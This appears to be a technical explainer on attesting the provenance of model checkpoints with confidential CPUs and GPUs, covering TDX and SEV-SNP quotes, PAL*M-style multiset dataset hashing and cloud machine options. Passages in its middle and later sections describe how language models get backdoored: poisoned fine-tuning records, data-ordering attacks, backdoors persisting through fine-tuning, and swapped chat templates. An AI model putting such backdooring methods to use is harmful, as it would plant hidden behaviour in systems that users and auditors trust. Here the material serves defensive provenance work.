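# Using confidential GPUs to attest which training run produced a model checkpoint

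## The claim and the hardware that signs it

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's weights at one point in training, often together with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A reader cannot tell from the weights how they were produced. Attested training records that history in a training statement, a signed record that identifies the checkpoint and the code, configuration and data that produced it. To create the statement, the computer that runs the training signs a report on its software, and the training software adds fingerprints of its inputs and of the checkpoint file. Anyone can later check the result against the chip makers' public keys.

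In ordinary business, people sometimes need to know which training run produced a model file. A buyer may have paid for a model trained only on licensed text, and want to know that the delivered weights came from that run and not from an earlier one on a wider scrape of the web. An auditor who has read a training script and sampled a dataset needs some reason to believe that the released model came from them. A developer who builds on somebody else's model, and inherits whatever went into it, needs the same assurance.

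Hashes and digital signatures, the usual tools for verifying a file, don't show which training run produced it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 scheme. Changing one bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash identifies the exact file. A digital signature over that hash shows that the holder of a private key endorsed the file. A company can still train on data it promised to leave out, write a description of a run that excluded it, and sign the description and the weights with its genuine release key, and every signature check will pass. Repeating the training would test the description, but it takes as much computation as the first run, and parallel arithmetic on GPUs often gives slightly different weights each time.

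A signature would carry more information if it came from a key that the company could not use at will. Recent server processors and GPUs contain such keys.

### Confidential machines

*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use through hardware-enforced isolated environments. The kind that matters for training is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host that runs it. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each confidential VM's data when writing it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that is unique to that VM and never leaves the hardware. TDX also guards against tampering. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), if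 software on the host writes to the VM's private memory, the processor flags the altered memory when the VM next reads it, and the VM cannot run again. An Intel white paper classifies the hypervisor (the host software that manages virtual machines), the BIOS and the platform's administrators as untrusted.

Vendors mostly sell this as secrecy: a hospital can rent a server without showing its records to the cloud company. A training claim puts the same isolation to a different use. Here the outsider is the prover, the party that ran the training and makes the claim, who may well administer the host. Isolation stops the prover from swapping the data or patching the weights halfway through a run whose software has already gone on record. (A prover who can open the server and tap its memory bus is a harder case.)

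Large models train on GPUs, which sit outside the processor's protected boundary. Bringing a GPU inside requires that it support confidential computing and be running in that mode, that its link to the VM be protected, and that someone check its attestation before use (Red Hat, 2026). A GPU that meets these conditions is a confidential GPU.

Confidential computing came to processors before GPUs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protected enclaves, which are small regions inside a single program. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes how one enclave could prove its identity to another on the same machine, and how a special quoting enclave turned that local proof into a signature that outsiders could check. AMD protected the whole virtual machine. Singh, in slides for AMD, dates its first two versions, which hid memory and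 then registers, to the EPYC processors of 2017. AMD described SEV-SNP, which added protection against tampering, in a white paper (2020) and included it in chips from 2021. Intel's TDX arrived with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors and reused SGX's quoting mechanism. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces GPU research back to Graviton (2018), which its designers could evaluate only in emulation, and HIX (2019), which left GPU memory and the PCIe bus open to hardware attack. NVIDIA could change the hardware, and its H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing built in. NVIDIA opened early access in July 2023 and later made the single-GPU configuration generally available. The Blackwell and Rubin generations also have the feature.

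### Who checks what

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, gives the parties their standard names. An attester is a device that produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's finding. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches that the device's signing hardware is genuine. In a training claim, the attester is the machine and the prover is the firm making the claim. They need separate names because the firm has something to gain from a false claim. The buyer is the relying party, and may run the verifier's checks herself or pay someone else to.

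The evidence consists mostly of measurements, which are hashes of software, configuration or data that a machine records for later comparison. To use a measurement, a verifier needs a reference value, the hash that known-good software would produce. Chip makers publish reference values for firmware, but somebody has to read the training script, build it and work out its hash. If nobody does, a valid signature proves only that some unknown program ran on a genuine machine.

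Someone could also pass off an old report as a current one. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that must come back inside the signed evidence. A returned nonce shows that the device signed after the verifier chose the number, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measurements themselves may be much older than the signature. A buyer who first asks about a checkpoint in March also could not have supplied a nonce for a training run that ended in January. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for attesting what was done to a language model, addresses this by having the party who orders the run, called the initiator, supply the nonce and pass the evidence to later verifiers.

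### How a processor produces its report

Intel calls the finished evidence a quote, which is a report of a machine's measurements signed with a key that chains back to the chip maker. Cheng and colleagues describe how a confidential VM obtains a quote under TDX.

1. The hypervisor loads the VM's first memory pages, which contain its virtual firmware. As the pages go in, the TDX module, Intel-signed software that manages confidential VMs, hashes each page's address and then its contents in blocks of 256 bytes. The running SHA-384 hash accumulates in a register named MRTD, and a final call closes that register for good. It does no harm that the untrusted hypervisor does the loading, because different pages would give a different MRTD.

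2. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero and take measurements while the VM boots and runs. Software inside the VM can only extend them:

   RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ value)

   where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Every result depends on everything that went in earlier, so software can add an entry but cannot take one back. The firmware records its own configuration in RTMR0 and the operating-system kernel, its startup files and its boot parameters in RTMR1. RTMR2 is for applications.

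3. Software inside the VM asks for a report and passes in the report data, 64 bytes that it may fill as it likes. The processor combines these with the registers and with the version and measurement of the TDX module, and seals the result with a message authentication code. This is a checksum made with a secret key, and only someone with the same key can check it. The key stays inside the processor, so at this stage the report is good only on the machine that made it.

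4. The VM sends the report to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave on the same host. The enclave has the processor check the code, then signs the report with its own private key. Now anybody with the public key can check it.

5. A second Intel enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key, using a key specific to that platform. Intel issues the certificate for the platform key when the owner registers the machine, after checking that the processors are genuine and in good standing.

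The extendable registers copy an older design from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor. A TPM holds signing keys and a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software extends with hashes in the same way. It signs the register values on request but takes no measurements itself, so its report is only as reliable as the software that supplies the hashes.

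To check a quote, a verifier follows the signatures back to Intel's root certificate and checks that Intel has revoked none of the keys on the way. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide says the verifier should also check that the VM's measurements match their reference values, that the report data contains what the verifier expects, such as a nonce or a public key, and that the components of the trusted computing base are recent enough. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the claim to hold.

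A claim about a checkpoint depends heavily on those 64 bytes of report data. A SHA-512 hash fills them exactly and can represent a record of any length, including one that lists a dataset and a 16 GB file. But the processor signs whatever it receives. AMD's reports have a field of the same size, and the sample code in AMD's guide *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* (Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos, 2023) fills it with a line of text declaring that AMD makes the best CPUs. That report's signature is as valid as any other. The hardware establishes that software with the reported measurements supplied the bytes, but whether their content is true depends on the software. A program that hashes the weights it has just computed and a program that hashes any file an operator gives it can produce identical report data, and the verifier can tell them apart only by their measurements.

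In AMD's design, a small security processor on the CPU chip measures the VM's initial memory into a launch digest. According to documentation from the vendor enclaive, the digest covers the pages' contents, addresses and types. The VM can request a report at any time, and the security processor signs it directly, without the local report and quoting enclave that Intel uses. According to Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos, AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which signs the report. The endorsement key's certificate identifies one chip and one set of firmware versions, which the verifier compares with the values in the report. SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's runtime registers, so anything loaded after launch must be recorded some other way, for instance by a virtual TPM running in a more privileged layer of the same VM.

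### The GPU's separate report

A verifier needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU, because the processor's report does not cover the GPU's firmware. Intel describes the protected environments on its processors and on NVIDIA's GPUs as independent of each other. NVIDIA publishes little about how its protected environment works internally, and Gu and colleagues based much of their account on driver code, patents and intercepted messages. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA. The GPU uses that key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records, which are hashes of items such as firmware and configuration, plus identifiers for the driver and firmware versions. The verifier looks up NVIDIA's signed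 reference values for those versions and compares each measurement with its reference value.

The driver inside the confidential VM negotiates a shared secret with the GPU, and both use it to derive the keys that protect traffic on the bus between them. A GPU report that passes verification shows that the GPU is genuine, has the expected firmware, and is in the right mode. It doesn't include a hash of the dataset or the checkpoint, so the software in the VM has to provide those.

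### A worked case

Suppose a small firm takes an openly available model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes all of them on about 52,000 records, each an instruction with an example answer. In bf16, a two-byte number format, the weights take up 16 GB. The job runs in one confidential VM with eight GPUs. The model and dataset sizes match an experiment by Chantasantitam and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the public alpaca-cleaned dataset inside a TDX machine. They used a single H100 and trained only a small set of added weights, so the firm's job is heavier.

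The firm wants to publish a statement that the checkpoint with a given hash came from a specific script, settings, base model and set of training records. Its evidence will be a quote from the processor and a report from each of the eight GPUs. The training program has to hash the base model and the records as it reads them. It also has to hash the finished checkpoint while the weights are still in protected memory, before they are written to a disk that the host controls. If the firm swaps 500 records before the run, the dataset hash changes, and a buyer who knows the correct hash will notice. If the firm trains as promised but ships a different file, that file's hash will not match the one in the statement. A buyer can also detect an edited script, but only if whoever set up the VM included the script in what the machine measures.

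The training statement covers how the firm made the file, not how the model behaves. Chantasantitam and colleagues attest the two separately. Their training attestation covers hashes of the architecture, configuration, tokenizer, dataset and resulting model, while their evaluation attestation covers hashes of the model, the test set and the score. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more broadly, to include assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, and a reader used to that meaning will expect too much of a training statement. If 200 of the 52,000 records teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, an honest run on those records yields a valid statement and a sabotaged model. The statement contains the hash of the poisoned dataset, so an auditor who obtains the records can at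 least confirm that the model learned from them before she looks for the 200.

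## Deciding what the statement covers: code, configuration, data and output

The hardware signs 64 bytes of report data without interpreting them, so the prover has to decide before the run what the training program will hash and in what form. Anything the program doesn't hash can change without changing the evidence. Two research systems cover most of what the firm with the 8-billion-parameter model needs to hash.

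### Laminator's training enclave

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel SGX enclaves and does all the training on the CPU. It relies on property attestation, in which the prover runs a computation inside protected hardware and the hardware signs hashes of the inputs and outputs together, tying them to each other. For a proof of training, the enclave reads a dataset, a description of the model's architecture and a training configuration, such as the objective function, learning rate and number of epochs. It then trains the model and releases it with a signature that covers the model and these inputs. *LAMINATOR* assumes that the prover controls everything on the machine outside the enclave, including the operating system and the hypervisor.

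The code needs separate treatment. Laminator runs ordinary Python inside the enclave with the help of Gramine, a library that stands in for the operating system. Gramine requires a manifest of the files that the program may open. It hashes the files marked as trusted, such as the training script and PyTorch, and those hashes feed into MRENCLAVE, the value that identifies an enclave's code in every SGX quote. If the host replaces one of these files, Gramine's check fails when the program opens it. The program cannot open unlisted files at all. (The manifest can also allow a file without any integrity check, and a reviewer should look hard at every such entry.)

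Laminator covers the data by replacing Python's file-opening call with a wrapper that hashes a file while reading it into enclave memory. PyTorch then works from the copy in memory. When training ends, the program hashes its output and places the hash in the SGX counterpart of the report data.

The verifier keeps a table of known enclave measurements and the kinds of claim each enclave is approved to support, so it won't accept a claim about a training run from an enclave approved only for accuracy scores. Someone still has to review the code before adding its measurement to the table. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which is supposed to limit what a model reveals about any one record. An attestation confirms that the program ran, but the program may implement the privacy method incorrectly.

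Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time of six small models. But a text classifier with just under 2 million parameters took 59 hours to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews, so this set-up is too slow for a model 4,000 times the size.

### Proof of training and proof of fine-tuning

Chantasantitam and colleagues, including three of Laminator's designers, moved the idea to a confidential VM with a GPU. Their framework, PAL\*M, defines each claim by its inputs, its output, the property it asserts and the measurements the program records. In the table, h is an ordinary hash and h_D is a dataset hash, which has two forms. A tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that a model reads, and an adapter is a small set of weights added to a model.

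| | Proof of training | Proof of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Architecture A, dataset D, configuration T, tokenizer K | Starting model M, tokenizer K, configuration T, optimization type *id*; optionally an adapter P and a dataset D |
| Output | Trained model M′ | Optimized model M′ |
| Property asserted | M′ = Train(D, T, A, K) | Opt is the function that *id* selects from a known set, and M′ = Opt(M, K, T, P, D) |
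| Measurements recorded | h(A), h(T), h(K), h(M′), h_D(D), and the GPU's attestation if the job used one | h(M), h(K), h(T), h(*id*), h(M′); where they apply, h(P), h_D(D) and the GPU's attestation |

The firm needs the right-hand column. The dataset is optional there because the same definition covers quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and may need no data. A buyer should reject a fine-tuning statement that has no dataset hash, even though the definition permits omitting it.

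Neither column has an entry for the training code. "Train" and "Opt" refer to whatever the VM's software does when someone requests the operation, and only the VM's measurement identifies that software. In PAL\*M, the program joins the operation's name, the initiator's challenge and the input and output hashes, and passes the result as report data. Six SHA-256 hashes take up 192 bytes, which is too much for the report data field, so in practice the firm's program has to submit one hash of the whole list and publish the list alongside the quote.

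Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an adversary who runs the host and can alter the disk, read and change network traffic, load a different VM image or assign a GPU with no confidential mode. A different image changes the VM's measurement, and an ordinary GPU leaves the evidence without a valid GPU attestation. The researchers trust Intel's processor and TDX module and NVIDIA's H100, and they exclude side channels, denial of service and physical attacks such as a device on the memory bus or a swapped GPU. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a firm that rents its server from a cloud company, but it matters a great deal if the firm owns the server and so has physical access to it.

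### Data on a disk that the host controls

Suppose the firm's program hashes the dataset file and then reads it again to train. The disk belongs to the host, which can replace 500 records between the two reads and restore the originals afterwards. The statement will then contain the correct hash of the original dataset, although the model trained on the altered one. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and exploiting it requires no flaw in the processor.

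The simplest remedy is to read the file once. The program loads the whole dataset into protected memory, hashes it there and trains from that copy. The firm's dataset is small enough for this, since its 52,000 records took up less than 90 MB in PAL\*M's experiments. The firm also gets an ordinary file hash, which a buyer can compare directly with one the dataset's publisher has posted.

Pretraining datasets are often too big for this. The Pile, a widely used text collection, is more than 800 GB, and PAL\*M's test VM had 128 GB of memory. Training libraries handle large datasets by memory-mapping them, which leaves the file on disk while the operating system fetches pieces of it as the program reads them. Hugging Face's dataset library does this by default, so a firm that starts from a standard script may have the gap even when its data would fit in memory.

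For memory-mapped data, PAL\*M hashes each record when the program samples it. The program should copy the record into its own memory, then hash that copy and train on it. Otherwise the operating system may discard the mapped data after the hash and read it again from the host's disk for the training step.

This produces one hash per record, which the program has to combine into a single value. A running hash, like the one in Intel's RTMR registers, depends on the order of its entries. Training programs normally shuffle their data, so every shuffle would give a different value, and nobody could publish a reference value in advance.

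### A hash that ignores order

In *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (2003), Clarke, Devadas and colleagues solved this problem for a processor that has to check an untrusted memory chip. They wanted a short hash of a multiset, which is an unordered collection in which items can repeat, and they wanted a program to be able to update the hash one item at a time.

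One simple method is to hash each record to a number and combine the numbers with an operation in which order makes no difference. XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, is the fastest candidate, but a record that occurs twice cancels itself out, and someone who knows enough record hashes can find another collection with the same total by solving a set of linear equations. Clarke and colleagues prevent the second problem with a secret key and a random number, and their version based on addition also needs a key. A secret key is unsuitable for a training claim, because the buyer would need it to recompute the value, and anyone who holds the key could forge a value.

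Multiplication works without a key. Choose a large prime q, let h turn each record into a number between 1 and q − 1, and multiply:

   MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) mod q

Here b runs over the distinct records in the multiset M, and M_b is the number of times b occurs. Adding a record takes one more multiplication. Separate data-loading processes can each keep a partial product and combine these by multiplication at the end.

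A forger would need a different collection with the same product. Dividing one product by the other would give exponents, not all zero, for which the product of the h(b) raised to those exponents is 1. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding such a collection is infeasible if h behaves like a random function and discrete logarithms are infeasible to compute. (The discrete logarithm of y to a known base g is the x for which g^x = y in the same arithmetic.) PAL\*M's prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime and SHA-256. The proof assumes record hashes spread over the whole range up to q, so an implementer should expand each 256-bit SHA-256 result to about 2,048 bits before multiplying.

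In a toy case with q = 101, three records hash to 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which is 3 × 101 + 82, so the multiset hash is 82. If the program reads the third record first, it computes 11 × 5 × 7, which is also 385, and the hash is still 82. If the host alters the second record and its hash becomes 8, the product is 440, which is 4 × 101 + 36, so the multiset hash changes to 36. A modulus this small gives no security. For example, records that hash to 1, 2 and 41 also give 82.

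*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can stop a model from learning, or introduce backdoors, by changing only the order in which the model receives its data, leaving the dataset and architecture unchanged. If PAL\*M multiplied the hashes of the bare records, a host could do the same. It could return record 2 when the program asked for record 1, and later return record 1 when the program asked for record 2, and the product would still be 82.

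PAL\*M therefore hashes each record joined to the index the program requested. In the toy case, 5 is now the hash of "record A, index 1" and 7 the hash of "record B, index 2". After the swap, the program hashes "record B, index 1" and "record A, index 2". These new strings have unrelated hashes, say 23 and 60, and 23 × 60 × 11 leaves a remainder of 30. The index should have a fixed width, because otherwise a record ending in 1 with index 2 could produce the same string as a shorter record with index 12. Clarke and colleagues' memory checker joins each value to its address for the same reason, and adds a time stamp because memory contents change.

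Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that the construction works for a program that requests every index exactly once. If the final product matches the reference value, then either every record was the right one for its index or the host has found a collision in the multiset hash.

Reading each record exactly once takes some care. Some data loaders drop the last incomplete batch, and some samplers repeat a few records to fill it. Either way, an honest run gives the wrong product. Three passes over the data give the cube of the expected value (9 in the toy case). It is easier to start a new product for each pass and record them all. If a run reads only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which combines hashes of records in pairs until a single root hash remains. The program then checks each record against the root with a chain of hashes, about 16 for 52,000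 records. The tree also lets the program detect a false record immediately, whereas the product reveals it only after the pass has ended and the firm has paid for the GPU time.

### Matching the hash to a dataset somebody knows

A buyer may have only an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the dataset, while the training statement contains a multiset hash. PAL\*M links the two with a separate attested operation called measurement binding, which computes both hashes of the same dataset and signs them as a pair. One binding can be used for every later run on the same data.

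Preprocessing causes a similar mismatch. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, the training program read sequences of 1,024 tokens that an earlier step had made from the text. The dataset hash in a statement about such a run identifies the token sequences. A buyer who has the original text also needs a proof of preprocessing, which records the dataset's hash before and after the conversion. She can then check that the output hash in that proof equals the dataset hash in the training statement.

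If the records are confidential, she can't learn anything about them from the hash alone. Laminator and PAL\*M both let another measured program compute a statistic over the dataset, such as the ratio of men to women, and sign it together with the dataset's hash. The firm could use this method to count how many of its 52,000 records come from outside a list of licensed sources. For facts that no program can compute, such as where the data came from, Duddu and colleagues propose that a trusted outside body inspect the data and certify its hash.

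### The order of sampling

With the index included, a buyer can detect a host that returns the wrong record. She can't tell the order in which the program requested the records, because the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 both give 82.

That order can determine whether a poisoned dataset produces a poisoned model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the backdoor worked best when the poisoned records were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came near the beginning, later training on clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Training runs with the same dataset hash can therefore produce either a backdoored model or a nearly clean one.

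So the VM has to measure the sampler's code, and the hashed configuration has to include the sampler's random seed. An auditor who has both can run the sampler alone, without a GPU, and list every record in order. The program can also keep an ordinary running hash of the indices it requests, which takes almost no compute and lets the auditor check her list against it. The firm could still try several seeds and publish only the run it prefers. Deriving the seed from a challenge that the buyer supplies before the run prevents this.

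PAL\*M's formal verification doesn't fill this gap. Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, which searches a protocol's possible executions for violations of a stated property. They covered datasets in memory and on disk, each with public and with private outputs. Tamarin proved that any quote the verifier accepts came from the genuine quoting enclave, that the VM had started with the reported image, and that the output came from running the named operation on the given inputs. In the model of a dataset on disk, though, the program always reads records in index order. It assumes that equal multiset hashes mean equal sampling sequences, and concludes that they mean equal trained models. The pen-and-paper proof of that assumption shows only that each record matches its index, so the conclusion fails for a shuffled run unless the sampler and seed are also fixed. The Tamarin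 model also treats the VM and GPU as one trusted unit and training as deterministic. The verification is therefore good evidence about how the protocol handles keys and quotes, but weaker evidence about training.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a different design that records order from the start and uses no confidential hardware. Its program writes a chained record for every update, with commitments to the batch and to the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The system checks a random sample of updates by replaying them. Someone can later query whether a particular example was in the training data or, if the model and data are open, whether it was absent. The method slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by a factor of at most 1.19. Its practical version depends on an obfuscated program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge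 or modify, and a sceptical buyer may prefer to rely on a chip. A program in a confidential VM could keep the same kind of batch-by-batch record.

### What provers leave out

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) gives a useful checklist of what to record about a run: dataset hashes and the sampling policy; training scripts, configuration and commits; dependency lockfiles and the container's hash; the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and seeds; the accelerator type and driver versions; and the start and end times, a checksum of the logs and the hashes of the outputs. It is easier to leave something out of the record with a confidential VM than with Laminator's enclave, because Gramine blocks every file that isn't in its manifest, while a VM runs a full operating system that will open any file or network connection unless configured not to.

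The statement often fails to cover the training container. A measured VM may start up and then download the container by a tag such as "latest". Unless something measures the container after the download, the quote is the same whichever container the tag pointed to, so the buyer can't use it to tell two different training scripts apart. Naming the container by its hash inside the measured image solves this. Libraries installed at start-up cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Auditors tend to discover the gap months later, when they rebuild the environment from the same commit, get newer versions, and have no recorded hash to identify the ones the run used.

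An auditor who repeats the first few steps will notice a missing seed, because two honest runs should use identical batches even if their weights differ slightly.

Leaving out the base model is more serious. A fine-tuning statement could list 52,000 harmless records and still describe a checkpoint with a backdoor inherited from its starting weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which a backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still worked 100% of the time after clean-up training and further training on unrelated tasks. A missing base-model hash is easy to spot in a proof of fine-tuning, but a prover could present the job as training from scratch, with a hash of the architecture and a script that secretly loads existing weights. The training log would reveal this if the measured program wrote it. A language model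 with random weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 11.8, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, while a pretrained model starts far lower.

The files that accompany the weights matter too. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manipulated tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split, and a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. If the statement omits the tokenizer, an auditor who tokenizes the published text may get sequences that don't match the recorded dataset hash and have no way to find out why. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a model in GGUF, a format that packs everything into one file, and replaces only the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that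 the model reads. He republishes the file, and a hash of the weights alone would still match.

The output entry should therefore be the hash of a manifest that lists every file the firm ships, including each piece of the 16 GB of weights, the model's configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. If a later run will resume from the checkpoint, the manifest must also list the optimizer state. Converting or quantizing the model afterwards produces files that the statement doesn't cover, so the firm needs a second statement to connect those files to the first.

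Data that the program fetches during the run, including replies from another model's API, is the hardest omission to detect, because the hash of the local dataset can still be correct. The step count sometimes reveals it. For example, three passes over 52,000 records in batches of 16 take 9,750 steps. If the log shows 11,000, the program processed 20,000 extra examples, which either came from elsewhere or were repeats. This check would miss a program that mixes outside data into its existing batches. The dependable solution is a measured image that either has no network access during training or passes every read through the function that does the hashing.

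### Whole-file hashing in Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) has broader coverage but coarser measurements. It hashes every file that goes into or comes out of each stage of a model's life, from data processing to deployment. It runs the pipeline's code in a confidential VM and signs a record of each stage with a key generated in that VM. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back through its history. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the language model BERT and the other for a model that ranks search results.

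Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that hashing whole files leaves the time-of-check gap open when a program samples records from disk. This is true of memory-mapped data, but a pipeline has no such gap if it copies a file into protected memory, hashes the copy and trains from it. PAL\*M does this with small datasets.

Atlas's treatment of GPUs is the bigger problem for the firm. Atlas leaves GPU execution outside its trusted computing base, and Spoczynski and colleagues list attestation of GPUs and other accelerators among the unsolved difficulties. The firm's eight GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in its job. An Atlas record could establish what data the VM read and what weights the GPUs returned to it, but a GPU with altered firmware could have returned weights the prover chose. The firm could still use Atlas's chain of records for the stages before and after training, and a PAL\*M-style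 statement with GPU evidence for the training run.

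## Choosing a machine: what cloud confidential GPU virtual machines attest

The firm with the 8-billion-parameter model planned to train in one confidential VM with eight GPUs, but every confidential GPU VM in Azure's and Google Cloud's documentation has a single GPU.

Memory will be the firm's main difficulty. Training with Adam, a common optimizer, usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two each for the weight and its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages. This model would therefore need 128 GB, plus room for the intermediate results of each batch, but Azure's GPU has only 94 GB. Storing everything in two-byte numbers and dropping the precise copy would cut the 128 GB to 64 GB but make the calculations less precise. The firm could also train only an adapter, or look for an eight-GPU machine at a smaller provider.

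### What each provider rents

Microsoft's *GPU options* lists one confidential GPU family for Azure, which combines AMD SEV-SNP processors with NVIDIA's H100. According to Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series*, each VM has one H100, 40 processor cores and 320 GiB of memory. Azure also rents TDX machines, but the series it released in February 2026 have no GPUs. Reports about Azure's TDX evidence still matter to the firm because the AMD machines use the same design.

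Google has two confidential GPU machines. The A3, with TDX and one H100, became generally available in July 2025, and the G4, with one RTX PRO 6000, in August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* specifies plain AMD SEV for the G4, which lacks the protection against tampering that SEV-SNP added. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out joining several of these VMs into a cluster for one job. Customers can't reserve an A3. They can use either spare capacity, which Google may reclaim at any time, or a "flex-start" machine, which lasts at most seven days. A long run therefore has to survive interruptions, and each restart is a new boot that produces new attestation evidence.

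An attestation from Amazon's Nitro system is a single document whose signature leads back to Amazon's own root certificate, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. This makes it easy to check, but the isolation comes from Amazon's hypervisor, without the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide. The buyer therefore has to trust Amazon for both the signature and the isolation. The document also contains no report signed with a GPU maker's key. A firm that trains on Amazon's GPUs would probably have to rely on a TPM record.

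Among the specialists, Phala Cloud offers GPUs and TDX machines in other companies' data centres, and runs customers' software on a system called dstack. Intel is the root of trust for the processor's evidence. The GPU model and the number per VM may depend on the host, so the firm should get both in writing before it designs the job. OVH and OpenMetal rent whole TDX servers, on which the customer runs the hypervisor. Intel (2026) describes a service, Intel Trust Authority, that accepts a TDX quote and the evidence of up to eight GPUs in one request, so checking eight GPUs is not the obstacle. Intel lists the H100 and the newer B200 as supported.

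### Azure's paravisor

On Azure, the launch measurement (MRTD on Intel's processors, the launch digest on AMD's) covers Microsoft's code. Each confidential VM starts with a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software that runs inside the protected memory with more privilege than the customer's operating system. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM, a software version of a TPM chip.

Microsoft confirms that on both AMD and Intel machines, the hardware report covers the paravisor and the UEFI firmware that starts the operating system. Only the virtual TPM records the operating system itself, so a buyer won't find a hash of the firm's kernel in the AMD report.

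She can still check the whole chain:

1. AMD's certificates verify the hardware report.
2. The measurement in the report identifies the paravisor.
3. The report data contains the hash of a JSON record that Microsoft calls the runtime claims. This record includes the virtual TPM's public key.
4. That key verifies a signed list of the TPM's registers (PCRs).
5. The boot log shows which entries produced the register values.

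Azure's certificate authority also certifies the virtual TPM's key, so the buyer gets the operator's statement that the VM ran in Azure. AMD's signature doesn't provide this.

On Azure, the report data field holds a hash of the runtime claims, so the firm cannot put its own value there. Instead, the firm writes its 64 bytes to a reserved location in the virtual TPM, Azure includes them in the runtime claims, and the hardware signs the hash of those claims. A verifier written for a plain AMD machine would look for the firm's value in the report data field and reject valid evidence.

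The firm has administrator rights in its own VM, so the buyer needs to know that the firm can't rewrite the TPM's records. Microsoft explains that the processor's privilege levels keep the operating system out of the paravisor's memory. Microsoft itself could still write a paravisor that falsifies those records. It has published the source code of a newer paravisor, OpenHCL, but *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026) describes the TDX machines as the first to use it. The H100 series is older, so the firm should ask which paravisor it runs. Even with OpenHCL, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, outsiders can't rebuild the published source and match it to the measurement in a report. Microsoft's *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ* calls Azure's attestation at boot "opaque to the user",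 although customers can collect and check the evidence themselves afterwards.

### Google's A3 and its missing reference values

The A3 has no paravisor, so the TDX registers record the customer's own boot. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* assigns them as follows:

| Register | Contents on Google Cloud |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration, including ACPI tables and Secure Boot settings |
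| RTMR1 | Boot loader |
| RTMR2 | Kernel and its command line |
| RTMR3 | Whatever the customer adds |

Cheng and colleagues' general account of TDX puts the kernel in RTMR1, so a verifier should work from the cloud's own list.

The quote's certificate chain ends at Intel. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* shows that Google keeps copies of Intel's certificates and passes them to the VM, but does not sign the quote. Google signs a separate endorsement of its firmware. In Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the customer downloads this endorsement, checks Google's signature and compares the MRTD in the quote with the endorsed value.

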